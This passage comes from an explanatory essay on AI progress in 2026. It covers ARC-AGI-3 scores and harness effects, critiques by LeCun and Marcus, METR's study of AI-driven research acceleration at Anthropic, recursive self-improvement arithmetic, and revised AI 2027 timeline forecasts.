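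The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best model at the time scored 0.5%. The later scores in the table come from The Decoder, the foundation's July post *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | Model | Score on the standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
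| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness kept only the notes that Astra chose to write between one move and the next. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features.

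Critics argue that the higher score is due as much to the harness, the software around the model, as to the model itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on OpenAI's preferred harness, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the standard one. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although these scores came from different harnesses. When both models use the standard harness, Astra's score is 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's.

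The 99.9% seems a fairer basis for comparison with people than the critics suggest. The second harness improves Astra's memory but doesn't supply the rules of any game, and the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

A more serious doubt is how new the games were to Astra. Even if it had never seen these particular games, it could have practiced extensively on similar ones. The format had been public since March, and a company could generate thousands of such games and reward a model for winning them. ARC Prize's report doesn't rule this out.

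At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as marking the arrival of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize disagrees. It calls Astra's result on its test a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal.

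Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's report before publication. In an older podcast interview, which Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. That view is hard to reconcile with meaningful progress towards generalization, unless reasoning training has changed the models so much that they no longer count as the same path.

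### LeCun's and Marcus's alternatives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to keep the networks but train them differently. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that a machine should learn how the world works largely by observing it, then use that knowledge to predict the results of its actions before acting.

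Astra's results count against the view that language models can't form a model of their surroundings. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. LeCun could reply that a game on a small grid is far simpler than a kitchen, where objects slip, break and block one another, and the ARC games don't show whether Astra could model a setting that complex.

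Marcus thinks that deep learning lacks the explicit symbols and rules AGI needs. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that it had to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. He later called METR's 50% success rate a low bar, and in September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

Some evidence supports combining the two approaches. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program without any neural network on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of still puzzles. It solved 13% of the public tasks at $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.5% on the 2026 competition's leaderboard, which Case and Danger report is better than either system alone. Both scores are low, but the programs needed little enough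 computing power to run on the competition's limited hardware.

It is unclear whether frontier models support or weaken Marcus's argument, because agents already write and run symbolic programs. In a separate setup, Astra could run code and built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards. Supporters of the present path can say that a neural network learned to use symbols without anyone designing them in, while Marcus can say that this is the combination of neural networks and symbolic programs he asked for.

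### Observations that would separate the two views

Both sides expect scores on existing tests to keep rising, so new records won't settle the dispute. Their predictions should differ for unfamiliar tasks. If present methods produce general ability, each generation of models should do better on its first attempt at a new kind of test. If these methods mainly extend the range of familiar tasks, models should keep scoring near zero on new kinds of test until developers train for them, and then improve quickly.

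Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which fits the second pattern better. But the low initial score was partly due to the harness, and Mollick's keyboard is a small example of success on the first attempt. Current models' scores in the first week of ARC Prize's next benchmark will be more informative than any of their later scores on it.

Learning during use is another difference. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, so the result is strong evidence against the claim that such models can learn only from huge numbers of examples.

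But a new employee also keeps improving for months, while a model's internal settings normally stay fixed after release. What Astra learns in a game lasts only as long as its notes and stored reasoning. To test for lasting improvement, a company would have to keep the same model in the same job for half a year and compare its early and late error rates. OpenAI's rising success rates can't show whether a single model kept improving, because the company also introduced newer models during that period.

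The doubters' case is strongest for work without quick feedback. Every move in an ARC game has a visible result, whereas METR's staff had to judge AI-designed evaluations themselves and found none of them useful. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and produced the first issues of a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about coming park and water projects. The preparation was impressive, but only customers can show whether the idea was good. If an agent ran such a business profitably for a year, adjusting prices and replacing what didn't sell, it would be much harder to argue that this kind of progress can't lead to general capability.

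## Is AI speeding up its own development, and what would that do to forecasts?

Extending METR's trend at a constant rate assumes that researchers will keep improving models at about the same pace. That assumption fails if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which may then speed it up further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, so that it is 8 times as long after a year. If AI doubles the pace of research, the horizon doubles every two months and is 64 times as long. A forecast based on the old rate would be too low by a factor of eight.

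If the pace doubled only once, the line on a logarithmic chart would become steeper but stay straight, and forecasters could extend it as before. If each better model raised the pace again, the line would keep bending upwards, and any forecast that assumed a constant rate would soon be too low.

The gain has a limit if AI speeds up only part of the work. When AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged,

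overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the original time, and the other 20% is unchanged. The project then takes 28% of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the project could go only five times as fast. The remaining fifth might be waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, or deciding which results to believe.

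The formula also assumes that researchers keep working the same way. When code takes little effort to write, they can try ideas they would once have skipped, and an AI that chose better experiments would also shorten the waiting. Anthropic's code output is a rough test of how strict the limit is. A reader commenting on Kwa's note on the subject pointed out that if coding used to take half of the staff's time, and every piece of code needed the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The company reported an eightfold rise. Either the other work limits output less than that, or much of the new code has less thought behind it. Another commenter described the second possibility, in which people test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

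### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff had worked with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, they could see test scores for unreleased models, training computation, headcount, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

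The best-documented result comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the newer slope as 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic gained as much on these tests in the past year as in the two years before it.

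METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, with most near the middle. In a podcast episode about the study, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says almost every version showed progress about twice as fast.

METR's overall conclusion was its staff's judgment of the index, the interviews and other internal data, rather than the output of a formula. They thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News notes that there was some disagreement within the team.

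METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain. It reached the figure partly by looking for other causes, and was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. But in its view they couldn't explain why the faster pace had lasted. The timing also fits, since the index began to rise faster around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Employees told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas, mostly by assisting them.

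The 80% can be converted into a speed-up from AI in two ways. If progress is twice as fast, attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives a pace 1.8 times the original. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. At the ends of METR's range, the second method gives an AI speed-up of 1.2 and 2.4 times.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They can check the index more easily, but it covers only tasks with clear answers, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The index could also understate a speed-up. 80,000 Hours relays METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

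### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, all the extra speed must come from algorithms. If each used to account for half of the growth, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.5 from computation plus 1.5 from algorithms makes 2. If computation used to account for a third, algorithms must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the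 size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that economists call Cobb-Douglas, with equal weight on the two,

progress in algorithms = √(labour × experiment computation)

If computing power for experiments grows as before, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Sustaining the faster pace also takes more and more help, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, which is worth more than ten extra colleagues because colleagues have to coordinate.

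She notes that ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The match is weaker support than it seems, because METR gave those polls little weight and the equal split between labour and computation is only a convenient assumption. Tripling algorithmic progress would take about five times as much labour if labour had a weight of two thirds, and 27 times as much if it had a weight of one third.

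Conversely, someone who doubts that AI makes researchers ten times as productive has reason to doubt that it has doubled the pace of progress. Todd made a similar argument in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's researchers had said that Claude Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive and Mythos Preview about four times. Todd was sceptical that the gains were this large and thought that AI's help probably couldn't explain how good Mythos was.

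Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports a separate estimate by Anthropic that Claude led 26% of its research and development by August, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. Claude also collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work. These figures don't show how much faster Claude makes the company. If Claude mainly leads the easy jobs, the difficult ones may still limit how fast the company moves.

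### Other explanations for the steeper line

Part of the rise may have been a single jump. 80,000 Hours relays Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for this, he finds that progress has been only 1.4 times as fast. dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. This matters for forecasts because a jump makes models better but doesn't raise the rate at which they improve afterwards.

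Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. That is a reasonable defence of METR's judgment, but it requires readers to rely on evidence they can't see.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, compares the companies' records on the public index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025. The overall frontier has therefore sped up only once since 2024. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up came later because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

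This explanation weakens one argument for AI as the cause, METR's view that a breakthrough could not account for a faster pace that had lasted a year. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's pace has been faster for about two years, and the speedup began when agents were too weak to have caused it. METR's finding about computation also doesn't rule out a late change of method, because a company can change how it uses computation without buying it any faster.

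Catching up remains a possible explanation in METR's own analysis, since the speed-up falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggested another possible reason, that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether catching up explained the result. According to 80,000 Hours, he had expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but ended up convinced by it.

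| Estimate | New pace compared with old |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3–3) |
| METR's fit to Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Ord, with a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| Lorica, on METR's fit with other companies' models | 1.4 |

OpenAI's results also fit the idea of catching up. If AI had doubled the pace of research across the industry, OpenAI should have sped up too, since its researchers rely heavily on agents. But its internal index has risen only 17% faster than Epoch AI's (16.4 points a year against 14). The comparison is rough because Anthropic's 29 points come from a third version of the index. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September, which may have lowered its rate.

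Imas and Garicano explain the pace of the whole industry by faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR's result is compatible with this explanation because it rules out only training computation at one company. METR also studied the company that seemed to be moving fastest, and the recent pace of such a company is usually a poor guide to the average.

Everyone in the table finds some acceleration, and nobody has shown that AI contributed nothing to it. The evidence for a doubling at Anthropic is fairly good, but people outside METR and Anthropic have much weaker evidence that AI caused most of it. A second speed-up at OpenAI, after its agents improved, would be hard to explain as catching up.

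### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research. METR's *Notes* describe the central question as whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. Better models make research faster, but each further improvement takes more research than the last.

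A simplified calculation shows why the balance between the two matters so much. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research s times as fast, while the next doubling takes w times as much work. The time needed for a doubling is then multiplied by w/s at each step. The table starts from a first doubling that takes four months:

| | Research gets faster by | Next doubling takes | Months per doubling |
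| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback wins | 1.5 times | 1.25 times the work | 4, 3.3, 2.8, 2.3 … |
| Balance | 1.25 times | 1.25 times the work | 4, 4, 4, 4 … |
| Feedback loses | 1.25 times | 1.5 times the work | 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 … |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into two years. In reality, chips, electricity or data would eventually limit the pace. But this pattern explains how some forecasters get from a modest speed-up today to extremely capable AI soon afterwards. In the last row, AI helps researchers as much as in the middle row, yet progress slows down. AI can therefore speed up its own development without making progress faster and faster.

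The naive extrapolation, according to Cotra, is that the acceleration will compound and lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. 80,000 Hours describes a similar sequence, which requires each step to take half as long as the one before: Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in a year, then in six months, then in three months and then in six weeks.

Anthropic's data contain only one clear change of pace so far, so they can't show whether more will follow. METR thinks the speed-up may already be increasing and sees a significant risk that better models will accelerate progress further, but nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the break in late 2025, which is what a one-off speed-up would produce. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions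 to model training on its own, but that the pace could increase by default.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when capabilities improve, or when it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible reason. The policy doesn't require AI to do all the research. That matters because METR (2026) had objected in a May review that the company's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

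In its public August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe that number accurately, but readers would draw different conclusions from them.

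In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public position then changed within weeks. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic stated in a later filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It added only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had also promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace. The admission is notable because telling investors that it has reached a danger threshold may oblige Anthropic to adopt costly security measures. But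 the threshold requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so crossing it doesn't confirm METR's 80%.

### How *AI 2027* and its successor model work

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, reacted more strongly to METR's study than any other forecaster. In the scenario, a fictional leading company uses each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. AI takes over programming early in 2027, then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In the darker of two endings, it kills almost everyone by 2030.

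The scenario included many specific predictions that can be checked against what happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared the actual rate of change on each measure with the predicted rate, and found that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

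The grade depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories, the method they preferred, gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening during 2027. These dates come from dividing the time between publication and each original date by 0.65, which turns 21 months into 32 and 33 months into 51. At 75%, the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the rise further, before allowing for any help from AI.

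The group's later forecasts come from a mathematical model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model estimates how much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) this would take, and how fast effective compute will grow, taking into account AI's help with research.

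The original version counted programming as automated once AI reached a chosen METR time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the forecast depends on that choice. Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. These changes, together with METR's new task suite and results for newer models, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

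METR first put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about one hour in February 2026. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 11 doublings, or 44 months, in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast is at least a year earlier, presumably because he assumes that growth will accelerate.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated programming, or whether any does. In August they added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and the other, their favourite, on the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from this factor, since a factor of one means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if AI makes programmers twice as fast today and the remainder doubles every six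 months, it will make them three times as fast in six months, five times in a year and nine times in 18 months. This approach avoids the time horizon, but it relies on productivity estimates, which have often been wrong.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's study appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They combined METR's two estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling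 might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Their two assessments of *AI 2027* seem hard to reconcile. In July they found progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, but in November they found that the speed-up from AI had come five months earlier than in the scenario. Both can be true if AI became useful to researchers at a lower level of capability than the scenario assumed. Or the estimate of 1.7 may be too high. If progress at Anthropic is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3.

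Other forecasters reacted to the same study. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. He now considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than before. Shlegeris gives AI companies about a one in three chance of building it within a year. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027, although the hardest tasks may take longer to automate than the first quarter did.

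The agreement among these forecasters is weak support for their dates, because they all responded to one study and haven't seen its best evidence. If METR misjudged how much of the acceleration came from AI, the forecasters are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Others who take the study seriously have changed their forecasts less. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are treating a possibility as the default. He adds that anyone who believed the companies' earlier statements would have had little reason to revise their forecast in November. Naam argues that both *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. If he is right, scores could keep rising quickly while researchers' hardest work speeds up much less.

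Forecasts also depend on the model's structure. In February, before METR's study, Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters, and his version forecast 99% automation of AI research around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. A panel of experts surveyed in the spring gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century, but their definition requires AGI to cover far more occupations than AI research.

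A few more months at Anthropic's recent pace would separate these forecasts. By Naam's rule that five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 29 points a year means a doubling about every two months. The time horizon would then grow from the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra to about 2,200 hours by September 2027, compared with 400 hours at a doubling time of 3.6 months. This estimate is crude, because Anthropic's index may not use the same scale as Epoch AI's. The two paths would differ by a factor of two after five months, a gap METR could measure if it can build long enough tasks.
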